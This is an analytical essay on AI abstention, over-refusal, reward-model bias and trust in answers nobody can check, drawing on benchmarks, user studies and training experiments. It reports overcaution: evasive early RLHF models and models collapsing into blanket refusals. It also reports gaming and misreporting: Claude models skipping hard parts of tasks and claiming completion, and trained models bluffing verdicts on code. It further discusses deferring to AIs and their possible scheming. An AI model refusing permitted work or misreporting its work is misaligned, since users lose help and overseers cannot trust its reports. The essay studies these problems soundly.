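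The two Gemini models have the lowest hallucination rates, 4% for Argon and 11% for Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are both at 50%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Choosing Argon over Carbon would lose 100 right answers per 1,000 questions and avoid about 25 errors, which makes sense only if an error does more harm than about four right answers do good. The models might behave differently if the prompt stated a penalty, since they are told only that declining is better than being wrong.

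Small changes in the questions can greatly change a model's measured hallucination rate. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had reported a rate of 15% for that model on the old question set. The model's accuracy was almost the same on both sets.

### Over-abstention and over-refusal

None of these figures shows how many of the declined questions a model could have answered. To measure over-abstention, researchers have to make the model answer anyway and grade its answers.

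The experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how many right answers are lost to abstention. When told to guess because errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini got 58 more questions right per 1,000 and 559 more wrong. Its ordinary abstentions therefore lost about a quarter of the right answers it could have given, but avoided nearly ten errors for each one lost. Abstaining scores better if the penalty for an error is more than about a tenth of the credit for a right answer. Forced guesses may also understate how many questions a model could get right with a serious attempt.

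Training can make the tradeoff much worse. This happened when Mohamadi and colleagues tried high penalties, and when Yue and Vance used strict judges, which made their models stop giving whole categories of answers.

For the strongest current models, the evidence is less direct. On the old question set, Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy was 5 percentage points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model of its class, although Argon scored 23 points higher on the company's index of general ability. Argon may have declined questions it could have answered, or it may have memorised fewer facts. A run in which it had to answer every question would show which explanation is right.

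Over-refusal is a separate loss, in which a model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one and declines it. Someone about to scrub her bathroom might ask which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and a model that recognizes only the connection to toxic gas might refuse.

Over-refusal and over-abstention also need different tests. To measure over-refusal, researchers can write harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and count the refusals. They need to agree that each request is harmless, but they don't need to know the answer. To measure over-abstention, they need to know the answer but don't have to judge harm. A single count of declined questions mixes the two losses. AA-Omniscience could also mix them, because its grader would presumably mark a safety refusal on a health question as not attempted.

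### The work that is hardest to check

The larger loss of usefulness may be outside factual questions. Much of what people hope to get from advanced AI is strategy, research judgement and similar work, where there is no answer key and experts disagree.

One such hope is that AI systems will do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains why this work is difficult to hand over. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a picture, which people can do even though nobody can write down the exact criteria. The difficult cases are "tasks without clear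 evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

The main example is the safety assessment of a new AI system, in which researchers estimate how likely it is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. They can't release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much they can learn about the real system from each result.

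Researchers must then combine the results, which can go wrong even if every result is sound. Suppose they start with a 50% chance that a system is dangerous, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, the odds that the system is safe are 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of danger falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption, they may be worth little more than one paper, which would make the odds about 2 to 1 and the chance of danger about 33%.

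Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be harder to catch in research by AI systems than in research by humans. Training AI systems on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would, or use arguments that no human can follow. Copies of one model will tend to make the same errors, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to read.

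Bowkis and colleagues agree with the fallback's premise that approval is a poor training signal where people can't judge the work. But they reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that AI systems must learn to do this work reliably. They see two main ways to achieve this. Developers could train systems on easier tasks and find ways to predict what carries over, or split hard tasks into parts that people can judge. They say neither method is ready.

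It's also hard for an AI to abstain only from the judgements that are hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even automated testing involves many small decisions, such as which behaviours to look for and how to present the results. An AI would face these decisions even if a developer only let it write the code for a safety test and left the conclusions to people. If it abstained from all of them, it could do little of the work, and if it made them, there would be unchecked judgements in work that looked checkable.

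### The case for trusting AI with it anyway

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that people may have little choice but to defer to AIs. He expects that as AI systems become more capable, people who refuse to rely on them for a growing range of decisions will fall behind, and that supervision will eventually fail to keep the most capable systems under control.

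Greenblatt uses "deferring to AIs" to mean the reverse of deferral as used so far. In his scenario, people hand the work to AI systems, which do nearly all the research on their successors, manage outside dangers and make the strategic decisions.

He sets demanding conditions for handing over to AI systems. The systems must not be scheming against the people who rely on them, a problem he mostly leaves for separate treatment. They must do good work on confusing tasks that nobody can check, and keep sound judgement where they get little feedback. They should accept correction from some group of people, who would keep control of long-term questions of value, such as how the world should be governed. He also wants the systems to be only slightly more capable than the job requires, and preferably no more capable than top human experts, because he thinks stronger ones are harder to align.

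Greenblatt hopes that first systems that are good enough, even if imperfect, would make their successors wiser and better aligned, and that this would continue with each generation. He is fairly confident that something like this self-improvement is possible, but he says it is unclear how it works or how hard it would be to achieve. He tentatively guesses, without experimental evidence, that systems with a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside threats would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks.

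He calls a hurried handover hugely risky and would much rather buy time for safety work. He claims that if nobody can buy that time, handing over is probably the best option left, but he doesn't argue for this in the post.

In the threshold formula, Greenblatt's view gives abstaining a strongly negative value, because outside dangers keep growing while the AI holds back. Suppose a wrong decision loses 9 points and a right one gains 1. If abstaining scores 0, the AI should decide only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If abstaining loses 5 points, the threshold falls to (9 − 5)/10, or 40%. A worse alternative can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence. But the example doesn't show that any AI meets the lower threshold, since nobody can measure how likely an AI is to be right in this kind of work. A disastrous mistake could also lose far more than 9 points, which would raise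 the threshold again.

### What defenders of holding back can reply

Defenders of the fallback can reply that an unreliable answer may be worse than none. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between knowingly failing to find a way to align a system and failing while believing that the problem is solved. In the example of the ten papers, a developer with no evidence would put the chance of danger at 50% and presumably not release the system. A developer who wrongly treated the papers as independent would put it at 0.1% and go ahead. If an AI had declined to combine the results, the second developer would have stayed as cautious as the first.

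This reply is strongest when people have time to wait. It is weaker in Greenblatt's scenario, where a rival may release a dangerous system anyway. Even then, a false assurance could do more damage than admitting ignorance, because it removes the reason to keep looking for a better option.

A system could also decline a type of question only until people learn to check the answers, though the restriction would become permanent if they never did. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could help, such as testing whether non-experts, with the right support, can judge work that experts can already assess, or giving AI systems research problems whose solutions appeared after their training data ends. But they report minimal progress in training AI reliably on such tasks, and they expect alignment research to become harder to supervise as systems improve.

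Partial answers could save some of the value in the meantime. For the firm with three thousand emails, an AI could list the twenty that mention the disputed delivery, quote the relevant passages, and leave the firm to decide what they prove. The firm could check those passages in minutes, though it wouldn't know whether the AI had missed any others. For a safety assessment, an AI could run the experiments and list the assumptions they share without estimating the overall danger.

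Benchmarks can miss the value of an approximate answer. In AA-Omniscience, the correct answer to a question about the energy content of coke, a fuel made from coal, is 24.8 million British thermal units per ton. A reply of "25" might be adequate for an engineer making a rough estimate, but it counts as partially correct and adds nothing to the index, the same as declining to answer.

Greenblatt discusses a compromise of this kind, called partial deference, in which people trust AI systems with some tasks and keep others, such as strategy, for themselves. He expects this to matter well before any full handover, but thinks people would eventually become too slow to keep up.

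A developer could also let a few researchers see the AI's attempts at uncheckable work and treat them as suggestions, while keeping the researchers' reactions out of the training data. That would remove one of the pressures Bowkis and colleagues describe, because approval of this work would no longer teach the AI which mistakes people miss. The AI could still carry over a persuasive style it had learned elsewhere, and the researchers could still believe a convincing but wrong suggestion.

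## How users and developers respond to cautious systems

A user who gets no answer may keep looking for one, which the losses counted so far don't take into account. A tenant whose chatbot won't assess her lease might give up, but she might also call a housing lawyer, rephrase the question, or try a chatbot that answers everything. Whether the abstention protects her depends on which of these she does.

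### What people do after a refusal

The best evidence on whether refusals make users give up comes from chat logs. The same model sometimes refuses a request but, by chance, grants a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this as a natural experiment on 15 models, comparing how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. In seven of the 13 sets of conversations large enough for a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect could have been zero.

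Simply comparing users who were refused with the rest would have exaggerated the effect of refusals, because users who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply. For one model, Koala-13b, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3 after Kireyev adjusted for what people had asked.

Kireyev looked only at requests that a moderation tool rated at least slightly risky, so many of the refusals were probably safety refusals. The logs also stop when the user leaves, so they don't show whether someone gave up, phoned a lawyer or opened another chatbot.

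Some people ask again after a refusal. Among one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of non-empty messages sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. These users were unusually persistent and were making risky requests, so their behavior is a poor guide to what the tenant would do. When a chatbot declines because a question lacks a detail, the user should ask again with that detail.

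There is less evidence on how often people turn to a person instead. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, studied a high-stakes case using 2,550 scripted conversations. In each, a simulated user told one of 17 chatbots about suicidal thoughts, then turned down every suggestion of outside help. All the chatbots recommended such help at first, but some dropped the suggestion after one refusal while others repeated it ten times. Only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what was keeping the user from seeking it.

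The users in that study were scripts, so it can't show how many real people follow a referral. Nepal and colleagues cite earlier research in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line's details while searching online called it. So when a system defers but leaves the user to contact someone, the user may often contact nobody.

The evidence on whether users switch platforms in response to caution is mostly anecdotal. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI companions, found that people often asked for or recommended other platforms after a company tightened its rules on sexual or violent role-play. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which also drew on Reddit, found that users often expressed frustration with moderation errors and with the support they got afterwards. Posts like these show that some people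 switch, but not how many. The posts are also about content rules, and people may react differently to a chatbot that admits it doesn't know.

### Unapproved AI use at work

Surveys of unauthorised AI use at work might seem to fill this gap. The largest, by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, covered 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Nearly half of the employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive information to public tools, according to TechInformed. Australia's government skills agency cites studies of a narrower behaviour, in which 21% to 27% of workers used AI without their manager knowing, according to Startup Daily's *A new study reveals around a quarter of workers*.

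Neither set of figures shows that cautious AI drove people away. The Australian workers who hid their AI use said it felt like cheating, or they feared looking lazy or less competent. KPMG says employees choose unapproved tools because they are faster, easier and less restrictive than the official ones. "Less restrictive" could include a chatbot that declines less often, but it could equally refer to company rules about data. Convenience explains the published reasons well enough, and a survey would have to ask about refusals directly to show whether they also played a part.

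In the Melbourne survey, about two-thirds of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. If people like these switch from a cautious system to a less cautious one, they probably won't catch the extra errors.

### When switching cancels the benefit

Suppose a system abstains on 100 questions, and it would have got 40 of them wrong. Some users take their question to a second system, which is wrong 60% of the time on such questions. If a share s of users switch and the rest give up, the number of errors is 60s. Abstaining therefore reduces errors only if

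60s < 40, or s < 2/3.

Other users may consult an expert, who is wrong 10% of the time. If a share h does so, the number of errors becomes 60s + 10h. The table lists some combinations and their total scores, which deduct 3 points for each wrong answer.

| What happens to the 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first system answers them all | 60 | 40 | −60 |
| It abstains and everyone gives up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
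| 30 users switch, 70 give up | 12 | 18 | −42 |
| Two-thirds switch, the rest give up | 27 | 40 | −93 |
| 30 switch, 20 consult an expert, 50 give up | 30 | 20 | −30 |
| 30 switch, 70 consult an expert | 12 + 63 = 75 | 18 + 7 = 25 | 0 |
| 60 switch, 40 consult an expert | 60 | 40 | −60 |

When two-thirds of users switch, they get as many wrong answers as if the first system had answered, but fewer than half as many right ones. If those lost right answers are counted, abstention stops being worthwhile at a much lower rate of switching. With a penalty of 3, each switch scores an average of 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.4 points, compared with −0.6 for an answer from the first system. If the users who don't switch give up, abstaining has the better total only when fewer than 0.6/1.4, or 43%, of users switch.

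If everyone who doesn't switch consults an expert instead of giving up, errors stop falling once 60% of people switch, rather than 67%, because experts make a few mistakes and people who give up make none. But experts also supply many right answers, so the total score is far better at moderate levels of switching.

Users may also switch permanently to the second system and take all their questions with them. Suppose the first system answers 400 other questions and gets 10% of them wrong, while the second would get 20% wrong. If a share s of users switch, they add 60s errors on the withheld questions and 40s on the others, so abstaining no longer reduces total errors once s reaches 40%.

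Nobody knows what share of users take their question to another chatbot after a refusal. Kireyev's 3 to 17 percentage points aren't an upper limit, because they count only the additional users who leave. They don't count users who would have left anyway, satisfied with an answer, but who may leave for another chatbot after a refusal. The error rates for uncheckable questions are also unknown.

### How users judge a refusal

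User votes give developers another reason to avoid refusals. On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two models and vote for the response they prefer. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) used a trained classifier to identify ethical refusals, technical refusals and disclaimers in nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. Ethical refusals cite safety, law or morality, while technical refusals cite the model's own limits, such as having no access to live data. Disclaimers mention an ethical or technical limit but still attempt the task.

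| Response | Won | Lost | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | not applicable |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 4% |

The remaining votes were ties. Technical refusals are the closest category here to abstention, and voters punish them about half as much as ethical refusals, which is still a heavy penalty. But the category also includes replies that aren't abstentions, such as a model saying it can't look up today's gold price. Voters who reject that reply might prefer a rival that has live data, or one that made up a price.

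An experiment by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, separates those possibilities. They showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared answers, some right and some deliberately wrong. Most participants also saw two or four replies saying the AI was unable to answer. Participants rated wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than right ones on a five-point scale, but were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals.

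Giving a short reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were only two refusals. With four refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Explaining a refusal seems to help only when refusals are rare, and participants still rated explained refusals well below wrong answers.

Participants rated answers from a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than answers from one that never did. They were right, since half of the answers given in every group were wrong. Refusing had not made the AI any more reliable. An experiment in which refusals did remove errors would be a fairer test of whether refusing increases trust in the answers a system does give.

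Overall ratings of the AI did not differ between groups either, except that people who strongly dislike uncertainty preferred the version that always answered. A developer who looks only at votes on individual replies may therefore overestimate how much refusals damage the product. However, the study used only eighteen questions in one sitting, so it did not test whether people would come back the next month.

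Wording matters for safety refusals too. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people react to five kinds of response, from a flat refusal to full compliance. Participants liked full compliance best, even when they were playing someone with a harmful purpose, which is a good reason not to base policy on satisfaction alone. Next came "partial compliance", which gives general information without specifics and without an explicit refusal. It lowered people's opinions less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Explaining the refusal, or pointing to a safer topic, fell between partial compliance and a flat refusal.

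### What developers have changed

Models seem to have become less cautious in some respects. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images to models released from 2022 onwards. They looked for statements that the model is not a doctor or can't give medical advice. The share of answers to the questions that included such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. For images, the reported average fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

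The figure for images seems inconsistent with the paper's details. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, still included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the image type. A simple average across the four models would be about 10%. The 2022 figure for questions comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The definition of a disclaimer matters even more. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as one. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* counted both disclaimers and referrals, and found one or the other in 99% of responses. The task also matters. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of children's hip X-rays, GPT-4o gave an explicit disclaimer in 96.9% of responses. Sharma and colleagues found rates as low as 1% to 2% for chest X-rays and skin images with late-2024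 OpenAI models. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of back pain, disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images. The decline is real for one kind of statement under one set of prompts, but it doesn't show that chatbots have stopped advising people to see doctors.

A model may decline fewer questions because it has improved or because its developer has lowered the threshold for answering. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, and its successor answers 700. If the successor gets 20 of the extra 200 wrong, its error rate on the questions it answers is still 10%, so it has become better at answering or at choosing when to answer. If it gets 90 of them wrong, its error rate doubles to 20%, and the developer has probably just lowered the threshold.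 Users would see a chatbot that declines less often in both cases.

The medical results give slight evidence of better judgement about when to warn. Across the image models, disclaimers became rarer as diagnostic accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.64), and models gave more of them for high-risk images than for low-risk ones. But greater accuracy removes only one reason for a warning. Another is that a patient can't check a reading of her mammogram, which was as true in 2025 as in 2023. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why the disclaimers disappeared.

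Nepal and colleagues compared consecutive versions in five model lines. In all five, the newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner, and in OpenAI's two lines persistence fell by about half. The data can't show whether this reflects better judgement about when repetition stops helping or a lower standard.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI stopped training models to choose between full compliance and refusal based on the request. The new reward is based on the output, penalising unsafe content in proportion to its danger and rewarding whatever help the model can safely give. Someone who asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix could then get a warning instead of a refusal. On requests with both harmless and harmful uses, GPT-5, trained this way, was safer and much more helpful than the older o3, and its remaining failures were less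 severe.

OpenAI measured safety and helpfulness together, which gives better evidence of improved judgement than a lower refusal count. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. To interpret that figure, readers also need to know how often the model wrongly granted harmful requests. Neither change settles what to do about answers that cannot be checked. A reviewer can often recognise dangerous instructions by reading them, but a mistaken legal opinion may look just like a sound one.

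It is still unclear how much of this comes from commercial pressure. Companies have a clear incentive to reduce refusals, which lose votes and some users, but none of these studies examined how a company made its decisions. The pressure doesn't always prevent caution, as Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows.

### Proposed remedies

Common standards would discourage switching, because the user in the example would gain nothing by moving to a second system that also abstained. There is some evidence that providers can converge. California has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services since January 2026, and in September all 17 chatbots in the study by Nepal and colleagues made such referrals, nearly always in their first reply, though they might have done so without the law. The law doesn't cover what happens after a user declines the referral, and the chatbots' responses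 at that point had almost nothing in common.

The main objection to imposing the same rules on every company is that it could concentrate the market in the leading companies' hands. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, fitted an economic model to Arena votes and found that weaker open models have room to compete for risky requests when the leading companies' rules are stricter than theirs. The estimate comes from votes about risky requests, and the effect might be smaller for questions a model can't answer reliably. A standard for those questions would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector would need to know which answers were wrong.

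Making developers liable for errors would give them a reason to set a higher confidence threshold for answering, but people often can't prove, or even notice, an error in an answer they couldn't check. Suppose an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, so the system should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. If the developer pays for only one error in ten, its average cost per error is 0.9 times the benefit of a right answer, and its preferred threshold drops to 0.9/1.9, or 47%. Liability might also encourage blanket disclaimers, which protect the company without showing a patient which answer to doubt.

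A third proposal is to keep caution for high-stakes uses. This fits the evidence on users fairly well. In Pasch's data, people were somewhat more forgiving of ethical refusals when the request was clearly problematic, with a win rate of 11% compared with 7% otherwise. Explanations would also have a better chance of working if refusals were rarer. But someone has to recognise when the stakes are high. Across the models that Sharma and colleagues tested, disclaimers appeared in 12.6% of answers about mental health, 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake could easily be fatal. Stakes can also depend on facts the user never mentions. Someone who asks about a lift's weight limit could be doing a pub quiz or about to load the lift.

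Declining in more useful ways has the most experimental support. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that users in earlier studies generally preferred refusals with explanations and alternatives, which agrees with the results from Nahar and Zheng. Pasch found that refusals did a little better when they engaged with the person's request. Longer ethical refusals also did better, though length made no clear difference to technical ones.

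Partial compliance, which users liked best, suits uncheckable questions poorly because its vagueness hides that the model is holding something back. A tenant who got a general paragraph about leases might take it as the answer to her question and never call a lawyer. It would help her more if the chatbot said plainly what it can't judge, quoted the relevant clause, and told her what to ask the lawyer, though people might like that reply less. The experiments measured satisfaction and preference, and none tracked whether people eventually got a right answer.

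## When abstention is learned as a way to win approval

Developers can turn users' and reviewers' ratings into training rewards, so their preference for or against cautious replies can shape the next model. A reviewer who can't tell whether an answer is right also can't tell whether the model should have withheld it. She may approve of an abstention because it sounds modest, or disapprove because it wastes her time. A model trained on her approval could learn to abstain when people like it, whether or not it is warranted.

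Suppose reviewers don't understand lease law well enough to check a model's answers. They approve 70% of answers about leases, right or wrong, and 60% of replies that tell the tenant to see a lawyer. The model then gets more approval by answering, even when it has only a 10% chance of being right. If the developer tells reviewers to value caution and approval of referrals rises to 80%, the model gets more approval by referring the tenant to a lawyer, even when it is 99% sure of the answer. Because approval doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, this reward can't teach the model which lease questions to answer and can only push it towards whichever kind of reply the reviewers prefer.

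### What graders reward

Some of the earliest chatbots trained on human approval became evasive. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected two kinds of comparison. For helpfulness, crowdworkers picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the chatbot and picked the more harmful reply. Training then taught the model to avoid such replies.

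Workers compared pairs of replies and marked the more harmful one. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was hardly ever the more harmful, so it scored very well, and many models from an earlier stage of the project learned to defer as a result. They gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues point out that deferring is also easy to learn, since the model only has to recognise a sensitive request. A better reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it. But because the workers marked only the worse reply in each pair, the data never showed the model what an excellent one looked like.

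The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. In a follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), they also told the workers who compared finished models to prefer a nuanced, transparent reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. This instruction changed only how the finished models were scored. Under it, the older kind of model's harmlessness score fell late in training, and the researchers suspect this was because the model had grown more evasive. A new model, which learned harmlessness from an AI's feedback, was "virtually never evasive".

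These were safety refusals, and the workers could see for themselves that a refusal did no harm. The episode shows that models learn to decline in ways graders favour, but it didn't include questions whose answers the workers couldn't check.

Graders, however, dislike expressions of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a reward model (the part of RLHF that predicts human approval) gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with added certainty, and −1.86 to statements with added doubt. The human preference data used to train such models showed a dislike of doubt but no preference for certainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical responses. Reward models rated the version with higher confidence more highly, even when people had rejected the response.

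More recent reward models have the same bias. A sound reward model would rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model tested preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer expressed doubt. The researchers reduced the bias by finding how the models represented stated doubt internally and correcting for it. The corrected models preferred plain answers where they had ranked the original answers correctly, and hedged answers where they had ranked them wrongly. Confirming this required knowing the right answers.

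In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that language models acting as judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, but found no such gap for technical refusals, in which a model cites its own limits. A chatbot trained on a model's ratings instead of human ones could therefore gain by giving an ethical reason for refusing when it doesn't know the answer. If a tenant asks about a clause in a lease, "I shouldn't give legal advice, because it might harm you" might score better than "I don't know whether this clause is enforceable", though the second reply would tell the tenant more.

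*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that approval training makes models indifferent to truth because it rewards the impression an answer makes. It predicts that the result will be confident fabrication. The argument is philosophical, with examples but no new experiment. The evasive chatbots of 2022 suggest that the same indifference can also produce refusals; whether a model fabricates or refuses depends on the grader.

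An AI can also abstain from part of a task while presenting the work as finished. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from April 2026, describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large tasks that were hard to check. The models often skipped the trickier parts and reported that they had finished. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, the models called the missing part "future work" or a documented limitation, and reviewers often accepted the excuse. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, the models typically admitted at once that they hadn't.

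The researcher guesses that training had rewarded skipping the parts where failure would be obvious. Newer models have since replaced both. The post gives a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, but predicts that similar problems will persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it. The firm with three thousand emails, for example, might get a confident summary that leaves out the ambiguous ones.

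### When an unchecked reply pays better

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derive a condition under which training favours a reply that nobody checks. Suppose a model reviews short computer programs. It can call a program buggy and supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. It can also call the program correct, which passing tests can't prove. The model receives a reward of b for every "correct" and r for every "buggy" with a working example. When a program contains a bug, calling it correct is a bluff that always gets b. Looking for the bug succeeds with probability p, so it gets pr on average.

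Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model with GRPO, but without dividing by the group's standard deviation. If k of the n replies in a group are bluffs, the average margins over the group's mean reward are

bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: k/n × (pr − b).

In any group that contains both, the sign depends only on whether pr is larger than b. Attempts should therefore survive roughly when

pr > b.

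One coding model had a success rate of 0.735 before this training, and the bluff earned b = 0.3. When r was 0.388, an attempt earned 0.285 on average, slightly less than the bluff, and the model stopped reporting bugs altogether within 20 training steps. When r was 0.817, an attempt earned twice as much as the bluff on average, and the model still flagged 74% of the buggy programs after 100 steps.

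The ternary reward for abstention has the same form. Adding λ to all three of its scores doesn't change how the options compare. A wrong answer then earns 0, "I don't know" earns a guaranteed b = λ, and a right answer earns r = 1 + λ. The model keeps attempting answers when p(1 + λ) > λ, which is Chow's rule. The bluff here is a false claim of ignorance, which earns λ without any check on whether the model knew the answer.

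Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on grade-school mathematics with a small Qwen model that was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. They trained it for 100 steps at four penalties, running the lowest and highest twice.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy at which answering pays | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
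| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more, both times |

At the highest penalty, the model declined to answer even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Answering those would almost certainly have earned more reward than declining them, so the model had learned that "I don't know" was the safer reply overall, rather than learning to abstain only where it was weak. Che and colleagues analysed a similar collapse.

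In the third row, the model kept answering even though its accuracy started at 70.1%, below the 75% that answering required, because its accuracy rose past 75% within 40 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. Below the threshold, training makes attempts rarer but also makes the remaining ones better, and attempts can become common again if they improve before they disappear.

To show that checking causes the recovery, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery on logic puzzles, in which the model has to say whether a conclusion follows from given rules. The checker rewarded only valid attempts. The lottery rewarded attempts at random, at the starting model's success rate, so both rewards were worth the same at first. When attempts earned 5% less reward than bluffs, all four runs with the checker dipped and then recovered, ending with honest verdicts on 68% to 85% of the relevant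 puzzles, while all four lottery runs ended at 1% or less.

A reviewer whose approval doesn't depend on whether an answer is right is similar to the lottery. If the tenant's reviewers can't recognise a better legal answer, the model gets no more approval for improving, so answers that start out slightly less popular than referrals would tend to disappear. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't train with human reviewers, so this is an extension of their result rather than something they found.

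### How training on other questions interferes

The comparison of pr with b leaves out programs that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right verdict, and training the model to give it there also makes the model readier to give it elsewhere. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term, κ, for this extra push, so that honesty on the buggy programs rises only when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted toward the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. κ measures the push from the correct programs relative to the push from the buggy ones, adjusted for how far training on one kind of program shifts the verdict on the other. It starts large and shrinks as the model settles on "correct" for the correct programs, because training has nothing to compare in a group of identical verdicts.

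This explains why rewarding attempts only slightly more than bluffs isn't enough at the start. When attempts received 1.25 times the reward for bluffs, the coding model's bug detection rate fell from 66% to zero within 30 steps, then rose to 39% by step 100.

A much larger reward causes the opposite problem, because it also pushes the models towards answering "buggy" on correct programs. The table gives results for two coding models after 100 steps, with one run for each setting.

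| pr/b | Qwen: bugs flagged | Qwen: correct programs accepted | Phi: bugs flagged | Phi: correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Measurements before training had put the ceiling for the ratio at about 2.2. Anyone who looked only at the share of bugs flagged would have judged 3 the best setting.

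The mathematics runs did not have this interference because every problem had an answer. A realistic training set would also contain unanswerable questions, such as a stranger's birthday. By the same logic, rewarding "I don't know" on those could make a model decline questions it can answer, and rewarding answers too much could make it guess birthdays. A developer can choose rewards between these extremes only by measuring p, which requires a checker. Nobody knows p for the mortgage question, so nobody can tell which side of the threshold the reward is on. The experiments also used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and the thresholds for larger models could differ.

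### Legal prose without an answer

Training can produce non-answers even when the reward doesn't directly favor them. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward was based on citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was correct or even present. On 320 test questions, the share of responses that committed to "yes" or "no" fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

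After training, the model answered too few questions to show whether it had kept its legal ability. It was right on 65.7% of about 35 answers, compared with 55.6% before training. On a smaller test set, accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but it answered only five after training.

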